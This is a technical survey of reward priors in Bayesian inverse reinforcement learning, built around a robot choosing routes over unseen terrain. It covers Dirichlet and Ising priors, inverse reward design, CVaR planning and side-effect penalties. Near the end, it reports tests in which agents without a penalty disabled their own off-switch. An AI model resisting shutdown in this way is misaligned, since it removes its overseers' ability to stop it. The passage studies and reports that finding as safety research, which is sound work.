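When every α equals 1, the density is constant over the simplex. This flat Dirichlet is the uniform prior for weights that are shares, and it gives each of n features an expected share of 1/n. Adding seven more features to the village would lower the expected share of mud from 1/3 to 1/10. The distribution of each individual share is not uniform, and with three features, each share has a 75% chance of being below one half.

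Because the shares have to sum to one, learning that the asphalt share was exactly x would change the expected mud share to

(1 − x) α_mud / (α_mud + α_grass)

With the values above and x = 0.8, this is 0.07, about half its earlier value. If the robot also knew the grass share, the mud share would be whatever was left.

A Dirichlet prior cannot represent mud as harmful in itself, because no share is below zero. It can only make mud worth less than other terrain, which is enough only for comparing routes of equal length. If the robot used the expected shares directly as rewards, three cells of mud would earn it 0.43 and nine cells of asphalt 5.1, and it could earn more by driving in circles. The designer has to subtract a penalty for each cell travelled. With a penalty of 0.3, asphalt is worth 0.27 per cell, grass −0.01 and mud −0.16. A penalty of 0.1 would leave all three positive.

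Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, put a Dirichlet prior on the rewards of states. Their earlier work gave each reward its own Beta distribution, with both parameters set to 1 in the experiments, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1. They switched partly because the Dirichlet prior fixes the sum of the rewards, which separates their size from β. A flat version of this prior would give each of N states an expected reward of 1/N, regardless of its terrain.

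### A Dirichlet prior for weights that can be negative

Ellis and colleagues wanted a Dirichlet prior but also weights from −2 to 1. They convert the weights into shares with the softmax function,

shareᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ)

and evaluate the Dirichlet density at those shares. The shares serve only to calculate the prior probability of a weight vector. The planner still uses the signed weights. The paper requires every α to be above 1 but doesn't report the values used, so the following example again takes 4 for asphalt, 2 for grass and 1.01 for mud.

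Suppose the asphalt weight is 1 and the grass weight is 0. The prior probability of a mud weight m is then proportional to

exp(0.01m) / (e + 1 + exp(m))^4.01

| Mud weight | Mud's share | Uniform prior | Dirichlet prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.04 | 25% | 42.0% |
| −1 | 0.09 | 25% | 33.5% |
| 0 | 0.21 | 25% | 19.0% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 25% | 5.5% |

The mean mud weight is −1.12, compared with −0.5 under the uniform prior. The demonstrations contributed nothing to the difference.

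Mud's parameter has almost no effect, because exp(0.01m) is always close to 1. The low mean comes from the parameters for asphalt and grass. A high mud weight would take share away from both, and they have most of it on average under the prior. If the designer raised mud's α to 4, the same as asphalt's, the mean mud weight would be +0.62.

This calculation gives a valid prior over the grid, but it differs from the prior that a Dirichlet distribution over the shares would imply for the signed weights, because the softmax function compresses some ranges of weights more than others. The standard correction multiplies the density by the product of the shares, which changes each exponent from αᵢ − 1 to αᵢ. With the correction, the mean mud weight in the example would be about −0.62. A designer who wants the prior to express a particular view of mud should therefore check the resulting weights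 as well as the α values.

Adding the same constant to every weight also leaves the softmax output unchanged. Asphalt, grass and mud have the same shares with weights of 1, 0 and −1 as with weights of 0, −1 and −2, so the prior gives both vectors the same probability. The α values express only how the terrains compare with each other. Whether the worst terrain has a negative weight depends on the values the designer put in the grid.

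## The case for an informed prior

Demonstrations without mud can't determine what the robot believes about mud. The argument for an informed prior is that the designer should therefore use what people know about mud, including what it resembles.

It is often impossible to collect more demonstrations. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of learning treatment goals from medical records, where each clinician treats only a limited number of patients. Rare hazards make the shortage worse. If a hazard is present on one trip in 500, there is a 67% chance that 200 recorded trips will not include it. With 20 hazards that rare, about 13 would be missing from the recordings.

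The robot could instead be cautious and choose routes that do well even under the worst weights it considers possible, but it would still need some knowledge that separates hazards from opportunities. Suppose the new part of the village has a stretch of mud and a brick road, and the robot has seen neither terrain before. If its prior treats the two identically, so does its posterior. They have the same average weight and the same worst possible weight, so any planning rule that relies on the posterior alone will rate a route over brick exactly like the same route over mud. A robot cautious enough to avoid the mud will also avoid the brick road, even if that is the best way through.

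### Neighbouring states in adventure games

Ramachandran and Amir tested one way to supply such knowledge. In their adventure games, an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. A state is a list of facts, such as where the agent is, whether it has the key and whether the door is locked. Neighbouring states often have similar rewards. For example, once the agent has picked up the treasure, it hardly matters whether the door is locked. They expressed this with an Ising prior, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

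P(R) = (1/Z) exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. With the signs as printed, J must be negative for neighbours to tend to have similar rewards, and a positive H makes low rewards more likely everywhere. Suppose rewards can only be +1 or −1, with J = −0.5 and H = 0. If the agent learns that one state has reward −1, the probability that a neighbour does too rises from 50% to 73%, ignoring any other neighbours.

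Ramachandran and Amir (2007) generated adventure games by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge, then ran Bayesian IRL with an Ising prior, a uniform prior and a Gaussian prior. The rewards learned with the Ising prior were clearly closer to the true ones. However, they chose these games because they expected neighbouring rewards to be correlated, as the Ising prior assumes. They also report only the distance between the learned and true rewards, so we don't know whether the Ising prior would have made the agent play better.

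### What a soccer observer needs to know

In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) separated prior knowledge of the rewards' mean from prior knowledge of their covariance. They simulated two-player soccer on a 4-by-5 grid. Players can move, stand still or shoot, and the chance of scoring depends on where the shooter stands. If both players land on the same square, possession may change.

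An observer knows both players' strategies exactly, but not where the goals are or how likely each shot is to succeed. It assumes that both play minimax strategies, meaning that neither could do better against the other's strategy. Under a Gaussian prior with mean μ and covariance Σ, the most probable reward vector r is the one that minimises

½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

among all reward vectors that make the observed strategies minimax.

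The researchers tried three prior means. The first gave a player 0.8 points for having the ball, the second placed each goal somewhere along the correct end of the pitch, and the third placed each goal in exactly the right squares. They combined each mean with each of two covariance matrices. In the "independent" version, the rewards were unrelated to each other. In the "linked" version, the value of a shot depended only on the shooter's position, and all actions other than shooting had the same reward in a given state.

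The observer then used its learned rewards to play 10,000 rounds against an opponent who knew the true rewards, with a different chance of the ball changing hands. The last column gives the percentage of games the observer won, excluding games with no winner.

| Prior mean | Covariance | Error in shot probabilities | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | Independent | 0.45 | 0% |
| Possession | Linked | 0.07 | 49.6% |
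| Correct end | Independent | 0.22 | 37.6% |
| Correct end | Linked | 0.04 | 49.7% |
| Correct squares | Independent | 0.21 | 37.6% |
| Correct squares | Linked | 0.03 | 49.2% |

A player given the true rewards won 49.95% of games, and one that moved at random won 22.8%. So knowing how the rewards relate to each other helped more than knowing where the goals are. The linked covariance lets the observer apply what it learns about one state to many others, as the correlation between grass and mud did for the robot.

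The comparison favours the linked covariance somewhat, because the researchers wrote the rules of the game and could make the links exactly right. The possession mean is also a poor guess, since it rewards a player for keeping the ball and never shooting. That may be why an observer who combined it with independent rewards did worse than random play.

The study also has a case similar to the unseen mud. When players rarely lose the ball, they prefer to dribble it to the goal instead of shooting from difficult positions. The observer's estimates of the shot probabilities then get worse, because dribbling provides little evidence about shots.

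### Exploration that experts never demonstrate

Sometimes the missing behaviour is something the expert had no reason to do. In a problem from Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, there is gold worth 10 behind one door and a tiger worth −100 behind another. The expert knows which is which and always opens the right door. The agent doesn't know, but it can listen for the tiger at a cost of 1. The expert never listens, so an agent that imitates the expert picks a door at random. Without discounting, this earns

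½ × 10 + ½ × (−100) = −45

on average. If its hearing were perfect, the agent could listen once and earn 10 − 1 = 9.

Vuorio and colleagues state that the problem is unsolvable without prior information about the penalty for exploring. Their method uses a separate prior for the reward of listening and learns the other rewards from demonstrations. The planner uses only the mean of this prior. As they raised the mean towards 10, the value of the gold, the agent listened longer, found the gold more often and met the tiger less often. At exactly 10, it never opened a door. In a larger gridworld with the same kind of choice, the agent explored about as much with a middle range of means as it did with the true reward.

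The prior on the reward for listening may matter less than other information the researchers gave the agent. The method allows this reward to lie anywhere from −100 to 10. A uniform prior over that range has a mean of −45, so an agent with perfect hearing would expect −45 + 10 = −35 from listening first, which is still better than the −45 it would expect without listening. But the agent also had to know in advance which states were safe to explore. The researchers also chose the −100 limit themselves, and the demonstrations show only that the expert avoids the tiger, not how bad it is.

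### Priors learned from related tasks

A robot that has seen people do similar tasks can learn some of the knowledge that designers would otherwise have to supply. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use a hierarchical model, which treats each task's reward function as a draw from a common distribution. The learner starts with a prior over that distribution and updates it with demonstrations from every task. The result can serve as an informed prior for the next task. In the village example, a robot that had watched people drive in ten muddy villages would already have a fairly good idea of how people usually rate mud.

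In one experiment, they drew the rewards of simulated tasks from Dirichlet distributions whose parameters were themselves random. The learner received one 50-step demonstration per task. It lost less reward than a learner that assumed all the demonstrations shared one reward function, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks. The test favoured this learner because the true rewards came from the same kind of hierarchy it assumed. The rewards are also assigned to states, so lessons about mud would not automatically carry over to another village.

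Mandyam and colleagues use the related tasks to estimate the likelihood instead. They assume the learner has demonstrations from several earlier tasks and knows the true reward function of each. To estimate how likely an action is under a candidate reward function, their method uses experts' actions in the earlier tasks, giving more weight to tasks whose reward functions are similar to the candidate. In one test, they used a simulation of sepsis treatment and compressed each patient's 46 measurements into three features. The learner knew the reward functions of four earlier tasks and had to infer that of a fifth. With fewer than 1,000 demonstrated steps from the new task, its policies generally lost less reward than those of a standard method, AVRIL.

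AVRIL also received an informed prior based on the earlier tasks, and its results varied widely. In a small gridworld, its posterior stayed almost flat over one cell whose true reward was zero. These results count against that particular prior more than against informed priors in general. The prior was a single Gaussian with the mean and variance of all the rewards in the earlier tasks, so it contained no information about which states were good or bad.

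Their likelihood compares whole weight vectors with those from earlier tasks, so it can favour some mud weights over others even when the new demonstrations contain no mud. In that case it acts partly like a prior. But they also prove that, with enough data from a wide enough range of reward functions, their estimate converges to the true likelihood, which is flat in the mud weight. The information about unseen mud would then have to come from the prior.

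### Few changes and few features

A designer can also assume that the reward has a simple structure, without specifying what is good or bad. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to rewards that change over time. Many such rewards fit an expert's policy, so the paper looks for one that changes as rarely as possible.

The paper's gridworld has 25 cells and five actions, so the policy provides 125 equations per time step. If the reward can change at every step, there are 150 unknowns per step, made up of 125 rewards and 25 values of ν, a function that the policy does not determine. If the reward stays the same for two steps, there are 250 equations and only 175 unknowns, but adding the same constant to every reward still leaves the policy unchanged. The paper proves that its algorithm finds a reward function with the fewest possible changes,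 but not that this is the true reward function.

The algorithm needs a lot of data. It recovered all five changes in the simulated rewards when given either the exact policy or eight million trajectories, but with 200,000 trajectories it found only about one change on average.

The paper's other assumption is that a few features, which the algorithm has to find itself, can explain the rewards at all times. The researchers tested the resulting rewards in gridworlds with added walls or sticky cells, and scored each policy by how well it predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true reward. With added walls, their policy scored −1.252, against −1.250 for the best policy under the true reward and −1.324 for maximum entropy IRL, which assumed a constant reward. So simple structure can help a reward transfer to an environment with different dynamics. But the new gridworlds had no new features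 to value, and the robot could not work out whether mud is harmful from a preference for few features alone.

### Language models as a source of prior knowledge

Large language models contain much common knowledge about what is fragile, dangerous or valuable, and several recent systems use it. *GIFT* (2026) deals most directly with things the demonstrations never showed. Its language model infers a person's intention from the demonstrations, and the system applies that intention to new objects. After demonstrations on a real robot arm, the system correctly inferred that the person would want to pack modelling clay because it is an art supply and store a phone because it is valuable. It also treated misleading objects as distractors. Planning with these intentions matched human preferences for new objects better than planning with low-level visual features.

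*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a language model to choose the relevant features. In its experiments, a robot arm carries a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe each state. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o marks which of these numbers matter. Training then penalises the learned reward for changing when the other numbers change. An earlier method that used the instruction without this penalty needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well. On the real arm, the gap between the chosen trajectories and the best available ones was 45% smaller with the new method than with the earlier one.

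This knowledge could also make the robot ignore a hazard. If the instruction doesn't mention the hazard, the model may mark it as irrelevant, and training will then push the robot towards indifference to it. The model found every relevant number when the instructions were clear, but missed 9% when they were ambiguous, such as "Stay away". Another language model then clarified the ambiguous instructions by comparing each demonstration with the shortest path. After that, fewer irrelevant numbers were marked as relevant, but the model missed 12% of the relevant ones.

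A language model can also write the whole reward function. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, had GPT-5 write one as code, then learned a correction from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. If r⁰ is the written reward and r′ the correction, the total is

r = r⁰ + r′

A Gaussian prior centred on the written reward r⁰ would penalise large corrections r′, pulling the total back to r⁰ wherever the comparisons provided no evidence. In practice, the penalty was replaced with a limit of −1 to 1 on r′, so nothing pulls the correction to zero in situations that the comparisons didn't cover. On simulated manipulation tasks, GPT-5's reward led to higher success rates than a hand-written heuristic or a reward learned from demonstrations, but on a four-legged walking task, learning was slower with GPT-5's reward than with the heuristic.

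*QuickLAP* (2025) is closer to the Bayesian formula. It multiplies a prior over the weights by two likelihoods, one for the person's physical corrections and one for what the person says. A language model supplies the second, so the outside knowledge enters through the likelihood, as it does with the related tasks in sepsis treatment.

### What the experiments measured

The tiger experiment comes closest to measuring harm, because an agent that opened a door and didn't find the gold had met the tiger. Hwang and colleagues did not measure how often coffee spilled on the laptop. The adventure-game experiments measured only reward error. The soccer study measured reward error and games won. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf measured policy loss, as did Mandyam and colleagues. The paper on simple structure scored predictions of behaviour. The language-model studies measured agreement with preferences,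 shortfall from the best trajectory, task success or total reward.

These measures can miss errors that matter for side effects. A learned reward can be close to the true one on average and still have the wrong sign for the one terrain that would sink the robot. Policy loss includes harm only if the true reward penalises it and the test gives the robot a chance to cause it. Ellis and colleagues did test a robot on mud it had not seen before when they compared uniform and Dirichlet priors.

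### Relations between features instead of a list of hazards

A designer can write an informed prior by describing how rewards are related, leaving the learner to work out which ones are high or low. The Ising prior didn't identify any traps, and the linked covariance in the soccer study didn't include the location of the goals. These examples answer a possible objection that an informed prior requires the designer to know the hazard already, in which case a designer who knows that mud is dangerous could simply give it a penalty.

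The same approach could work in the village. Suppose the robot can measure how soft a surface is, from 0 for asphalt and brick to 0.5 for grass and 1 for mud. The designer assumes that

wᵢ = b × softnessᵢ + εᵢ

where b is the effect of softness and εᵢ covers everything else about terrain i. Let b have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let each εᵢ have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Before any demonstrations, this robot considers soft ground as likely to be good as bad. If it then learns that grass has a weight of −1, the mean of b falls to −1 and so does the mean mud weight. There is now an 88% chance that the mud weight is negative, while the mean for brick is still 0. The robot can tell the hazard from the opportunity, although the designer never specified that mud was bad.

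This prior works only if the designer includes softness as a property and the relation between softness and harm holds for the new terrain. Thin ice has a softness of about 0, so this robot would expect it to be as harmless as brick. A property for how much weight a surface can bear would help, but only if someone thinks to add it and the robot can measure it before driving onto the ice.

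## The case for an uninformative prior with cautious planning

A designer who forgets about thin ice can still keep the robot off it by giving every terrain's reward weight a broad prior and making the robot choose routes that would be acceptable even if unfamiliar terrain is bad. The robot then goes around the ice because it has no evidence that ice is safe. It does the same with mud, lava and any other terrain it has never seen.

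After the five choices between asphalt and grass, a robot that maximised expected reward would cross three cells of mud to avoid one of grass. A robot with the same beliefs that planned for the worst case would take the grass, even though the designer never marked mud as dangerous. The worst weight it still considers possible for either terrain is −2, so it would assume a reward of −2 for the grass and −6 for the mud.

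The demonstrations separate familiar terrain from unfamiliar. If drivers readily cross a terrain, very bad weights for it soon become too improbable to affect the robot's plans, while its belief about unseen mud stays as wide as the prior. A confident prior can remove the protection this uncertainty provides, because a robot that is sure mud is worth 0 doesn't plan for the possibility that mud is bad.

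### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this combination for a robot whose reward an engineer wrote by hand. The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wants, much as IRL treats a demonstration.

Let w̃ be the weights she wrote and w the weights she really wants. The robot works out how it would behave in her training environment if it followed w̃, and calls the average feature counts of that behaviour φ̃. The true value of the behaviour is then w·φ̃. The likelihood assumes that she is exponentially more likely to write a reward the better the behaviour it produces:

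P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

Here β measures how good she is at writing rewards, and Z̃(w) adds up the same expression over every reward she could have written. Bayes' rule gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

If the training environment has no lava, the lava weight cancels, just as the mud weight did with demonstrations.

Computing Z̃(w) exactly is impractical because it requires solving a separate planning problem for each reward she could have written. One approximation uses a random sample of those rewards. The other takes the denominator from maximum entropy IRL and raises it to the power β, so the robot updates as if it had watched β demonstrations with feature counts φ̃. If the written reward made asphalt the near-certain choice over grass, then with β = 5 the robot would have the same belief about grass as it did after the driver's five choices.

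### Planning for the worst sampled weights

The robot next draws a set of weight vectors w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and looks for a route that does well under the worst of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two versions. One finds the worst vector for the route as a whole:

maximise over ξ: minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

The other finds the worst vector separately at each step:

maximise over ξ: Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ)

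Suppose there are only two sampled vectors. In one, mud is worth −2 and ice +1, and in the other, mud is worth +1 and ice −2. A route that crosses one mud cell and one ice cell earns −1 under both vectors, so its whole-route score is −1. The step-by-step version uses the worst value for each cell, −2 for the mud and −2 for the ice, for a total of −4. If a detour has a reward of −3, only the step-by-step planner takes it.

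No single reward function in the sample gives a score of −4, yet the step-by-step version was much more reliable in a preliminary comparison. The researchers suspect that sampling explains this. The step-by-step version can use a different sampled vector for each unfamiliar terrain, so it only needs each terrain to have a bad weight in some vector, whereas the whole-route version needs one vector in which all the unfamiliar terrains have bad weights. With 100 samples and three unseen terrains whose weights are independent, each terrain almost certainly gets a weight from the worst tenth of its prior in some sample. The chance that at least one of the 100 samples has all three weights in their worst tenths is only about 10%.

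### Why worst cases need a reference point

When all routes are equally long, adding a constant to every weight doesn't change which route has the highest expected reward. But it can change which route has the best worst case if the constant varies between samples. Suppose the robot has to cross one cell, either asphalt or mud, and has sampled two weight vectors.

| | Asphalt | Mud | Mud minus asphalt |
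|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | −5 | −4 | +1 |
| Second sample | 3 | −3 | −6 |
| Worst case | −5 | −4 | −6 |

If the robot compares the worst cases directly, it picks the mud, since −4 is better than −5. That is a poor choice, because mud can be at most 1 better than asphalt but as much as 6 worse. The −5 for asphalt comes from a constant that demonstrations on equally long routes cannot determine. If the robot sets asphalt to 0 in every sample, the worst case for mud is −6 and the robot stays on the asphalt.

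Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points:

- **The starting state.** Its reward is 0 under every sample, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.
- **The training environment.** The robot subtracts the reward of its average behaviour there, and so falls back on routes with similar features.
- **All the routes now available.** The robot subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exp(w·φ(ξ)) over those routes, which turns a route's reward into the logarithm of its probability under the trajectory model.

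The training environment worked best as the reference point. The researchers think this is because their test maps were so similar to the training map that the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. This choice therefore adds the assumption that whatever the robot did in training is a safe standard for judging new terrain.

### Lavaland

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a gridworld based on their lava example. The robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The engineer's training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

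In the two simpler conditions, the robot's features identify the terrain directly. One condition includes a lava feature that was never active in training. In the other, two sensors agreed throughout training, but now the first reads lava as grass and the second reads it as the target. A robot that follows the written reward literally may drive onto the lava if that reward relied on the second sensor. The cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors recognise.

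The harder conditions have no lava feature. Each cell produces 50 numbers, drawn from a Gaussian that depends on its terrain. The engineer intends the target to be worth 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2. In one version, she fits a linear reward to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples of these terrains. In the other, she trains a classifier to recognise the three terrains and applies the weights to its output.

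In both simpler conditions, the cautious robot entered lava in a smaller share of runs than a robot that took the written reward literally. The results with raw numbers were much the same, although nobody had told the robot that lava existed. Many sets of 50 weights fit the training terrains equally well but give lava very different rewards, and some of them make it bad. All the methods did worse with the classifier, which was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target. The paper charts these rates but doesn't give exact figures.

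Inverse Reward Design never specifies the form of the prior P(w). In the simpler conditions, the researchers chose the written reward uniformly at random, but that reward is the evidence the robot receives, not its prior. They do argue that two rewards should count as equally likely if they produce similar behaviour in training, which fits a prior that favours neither. The Lavaland experiments show that caution can work without a warning about the specific hazard, but they don't compare a uniform prior with an informed one.

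The prior must still give some probability to a reward close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values would come close to what the engineer wants. Planning for the worst sampled weights would then help little, because none of the samples would describe the real danger.

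### Conditional value at risk

The worst case in a sample depends on how many vectors the robot draws, and one improbable vector can decide the whole route. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) replaces the worst case with conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages over the worst fixed share of outcomes.

Let X be the total reward of a plan, which is uncertain because the weights are. For a confidence level α, usually between 0.9 and 1, the value at risk VaR_α is the highest level that X reaches or exceeds with probability at least α. For a continuous distribution, CVaR is the average of the outcomes at or below it:

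CVaR_α[X] = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α[X]]

With a finite set of samples, the planner uses an equivalent formula that also works when several outcomes are equal:

CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) }

CVaR distinguishes the two beliefs about mud that an expected-reward planner treated alike. With α = 0.95, being certain that mud is worth 0 gives a CVaR of 0. The other belief has a 1% chance of −9.9 and a 99% chance of 0.1. Its worst 5% consists of the 1% chance of −9.9 and a 4% chance of 0.1, and their weighted average gives a CVaR of −1.9. Its value at risk is 0.1, which does not reflect the 1% chance of −9.9.

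Brown and colleagues combine CVaR with expected reward. Their planner looks for the policy π that maximises

λ E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)]

where ψ(π, R) measures how well π does under reward function R. At λ = 1 this is expected-reward planning, and at λ = 0 only the worst outcomes count. For a known environment with finitely many states, the problem is a linear program. A laptop solved one with 3,600 states in about two minutes once it had the reward samples.

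In the village, suppose the mud weight has a uniform prior from −1 to 1, the asphalt weight is 0, and each cell travelled adds −0.1 to the total reward. The short route has eight cells, three of them mud, and the detour has fourteen cells of asphalt. The expected reward is −0.8 for the short route and −1.4 for the detour, so an expected-reward planner drives through the mud. With α = 0.95, the mud weight averages −0.95 over its worst 5%, and the CVaR of the short route is −0.8 − 2.85 = −3.65. The robot crosses the mud only if λ is above about 0.79. But if the prior ran only from −0.1 to 0.1, the short route's reward could be no lower than −1.1, and even a robot that planned for the worst case would take it.

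### Caution compared with the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld with white and red cells. The robot saw one demonstration, which stayed on white cells but didn't show what to do in the top right corner, where the quickest way to the exit crossed red. With α = 0.95, the robot took the shortcut when it used only the mean reward, and also when λ = 0 and ψ was total reward. A low λ made the robot avoid red only when ψ was the robot's reward minus the demonstrator's.

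A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose the short route has two white cells and one red, the long route has seven white cells, and the demonstrator also crossed seven white cells. The robot has two samples, one in which both colours have negative reward and one in which only red does.

| | White −0.70, red −0.71 | White −0.10, red −0.99 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | −2.11 | −1.19 | −2.11 |
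| Long route | −4.90 | −0.70 | −4.90 |
| Short route minus demonstration | +2.79 | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| Long route minus demonstration | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer who uses CVaR without choosing a reference point may get a robot that hurries through the hazard. If the robot evaluates plans by total reward, the worst case is that every cell has negative reward, so it leaves as soon as it can. It takes the long way to avoid red if its reward is measured against the demonstrator's, because the worst case is then that red is much worse than white.

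In this test, red was present during demonstration. The demonstrator could have crossed it but didn't, so the posterior already contained some evidence against it. The researchers describe the robot as having no prior knowledge of the rewards and scale its weight vectors to length one, but they don't name the prior either.

Their other test used a prior without demonstrations. A factory has to decide when to replace the parts of ageing machines. Replacement is expensive, while doing nothing has a low average cost but a small chance of a very high one, especially for old machines. At λ = 1 the planner never replaced anything, and at λ = 0 with α = 0.99 it always replaced parts in the oldest machines. This prior was informed, since it specified which machines might be costly to neglect.

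### From small gridworlds to larger tasks

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to tasks with continuous states and unknown dynamics. At each training step, the program scores the agent's recent trajectories under every sampled reward function. It then adjusts the policy to do better on average and, with extra weight, under the reward functions where it currently does worst. The agent needs no more experience for this, because the program can score the same trajectories under any number of reward functions. When demonstrations were few and ambiguous, the resulting policies did better than those of other leading imitation methods, which settled on a single reward function.

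*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, reduces the compute needed to obtain the posterior and measures the benefit of cautious planning. In 100 random gridworlds, it compared policies that maximise the mean reward with policies that maximise the average reward over the worst 10% of the posterior. On the scale introduced earlier, the best policy scores 100 under the true reward.

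| Posterior and policy | True reward | Average over posterior | Worst 10% of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exact sampler, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Near-exact sampler, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Fast approximation, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| Fast approximation, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |

With the near-exact sampler, caution lowered average performance over the posterior by about 4 points, improved the worst cases by about 2 points, and made almost no difference under the true reward. With the fast approximation, it lowered the average by far more and improved the worst cases by less than a point, probably because the approximation is less accurate about extreme rewards. The learner's Gaussian prior matched the distribution that produced the true rewards, so we can't tell from these results how caution performs when the prior is a poor guess.

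The same paper has a simpler example, closer to the muddy shortcut. Every reward in a small grid is known almost exactly, except for that of one tile on the quickest way to the goal, which has a Gaussian prior with mean −1 and standard deviation 10. A planner that uses the posterior mean assigns a value of 8.0 to the shortcut and 5.2 to the way around, so it takes the shortcut. If it instead uses the mean minus two standard deviations, the shortcut's value drops to 2.7 and the planner goes around.

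The learner seems to have gained some information about this tile from the demonstration. With a standard deviation of 10 and the example's discount factor of 0.8, the value of the shortcut would have fallen by about 16 instead of 5.3. The cautious planner would have had an even stronger reason to go around a truly unseen tile.

### Uncertainty about where the person started

Two other methods use deliberately uninformative distributions to produce useful caution. Neither distribution is a prior over reward weights that demonstrations update, so these methods support the argument only indirectly.

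*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* infers that people care about vases from the fact that the vases are unbroken. This inference requires knowing where the person was some time ago. The paper compares a robot that knew this past state with one that had a uniform prior over all possible past states.

In a room with a vase in the middle, a robot that knew the person's starting point and one with a uniform prior over starting points both learned to penalise broken vases, but the second learned a smaller penalty. From many of the possible starting points, the person would never have come near the vase, so the intact vase is weaker evidence of what the person wants. The robot that knew the starting point also wrongly learned a slight preference for carpets, because the few routes it considered usually crossed them. This preference almost disappeared under the uniform prior, which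 made the robot consider more starting points.

In another room, the vase was far from any sensible route between the person's starting point and destination. The robot given the starting point assigned broken vases a weight close to zero, and broke this one on the way to its own goal. The robot with a uniform prior over starting points gave some probability to the person having started at a door from which the shortest route ran through the vase. It therefore treated the intact vase as evidence that the person avoided breaking vases, and went around it.

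Uncertainty helped here by expanding the set of routes the person might have taken, which changes the likelihood. The prior over the weights was Gaussian, and the robot planned with a single estimate of the weights rather than planning for the worst-case weights. If the robot in the village is unsure where drivers used to go, it may also do better by considering many possibilities than by assuming one, though this does not help with mud that no driver could have reached.

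### Randomly drawn goals

Attainable utility preservation makes an agent avoid actions that change its ability to pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a task reward R and a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂, …, which it never tries to maximise. For each of these, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s. The agent then maximises

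R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where ∅ means doing nothing. (This λ sets the size of the penalty, so a higher value means more caution, the opposite of λ in the CVaR formula.) If driving into mud cut the reward available for every auxiliary goal from 10 to 2, the penalty would be 0.8λ.

The researchers normally used 30 auxiliary reward functions, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. Five were enough in a test where the agent had to reach its goal without pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. The other four tests checked whether the agent would bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back in danger or interfere with a moving pallet. A penalised agent that looked several steps ahead passed all five tests. A standard agent without the penalty failed the crate, person and off-switch tests, and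 a penalised agent that compared only single steps still disabled its off-switch.

The researchers' explanation is that an action that ruins one goal tends to affect many others, so even random goals give some protection to the goal people actually have.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested the method in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The agent earns reward for adding or removing certain cells, and its side effects are the green patterns it disturbs. The paper used a single auxiliary reward, the output of a neural network that had learned to compress what the agent saw while exploring at random.

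| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Add cells | 28% | Higher |
| Add cells, with more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Add cells, with others appearing at random | 39% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar |

A purely random function of the agent's observations worked less well. It roughly halved side effects in the task with randomly appearing cells, but did little to reduce them in most of the other tasks. Some information about the environment's structure evidently helped, even though it had nothing to do with what people value.

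This protection depends on how well the agent can predict consequences. In the village, it would keep the robot out of mud if the robot could foresee getting stuck, because a stuck robot can't pursue most other goals. If the robot expected to drive through easily, random goals would give it little reason to stay out.

### Gold, brick and other good things

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the main drawback of their approach, which is that a risk-averse robot avoids "a giant pot of gold" for the same reason it avoids lava. It would also avoid the brick road in the village for that reason.

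Brown and colleagues suggest adjusting the level of caution to the stakes. A car that meets an unknown object on the road should treat it as a hazard, whereas a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can carry on. But if brick has the same prior as mud, any level of caution that lets the robot use the brick road also sends it into the mud. Ellis and colleagues instead use a rule that keeps the robot off terrain whose reward is too uncertain, but that doesn't distinguish brick from mud either.

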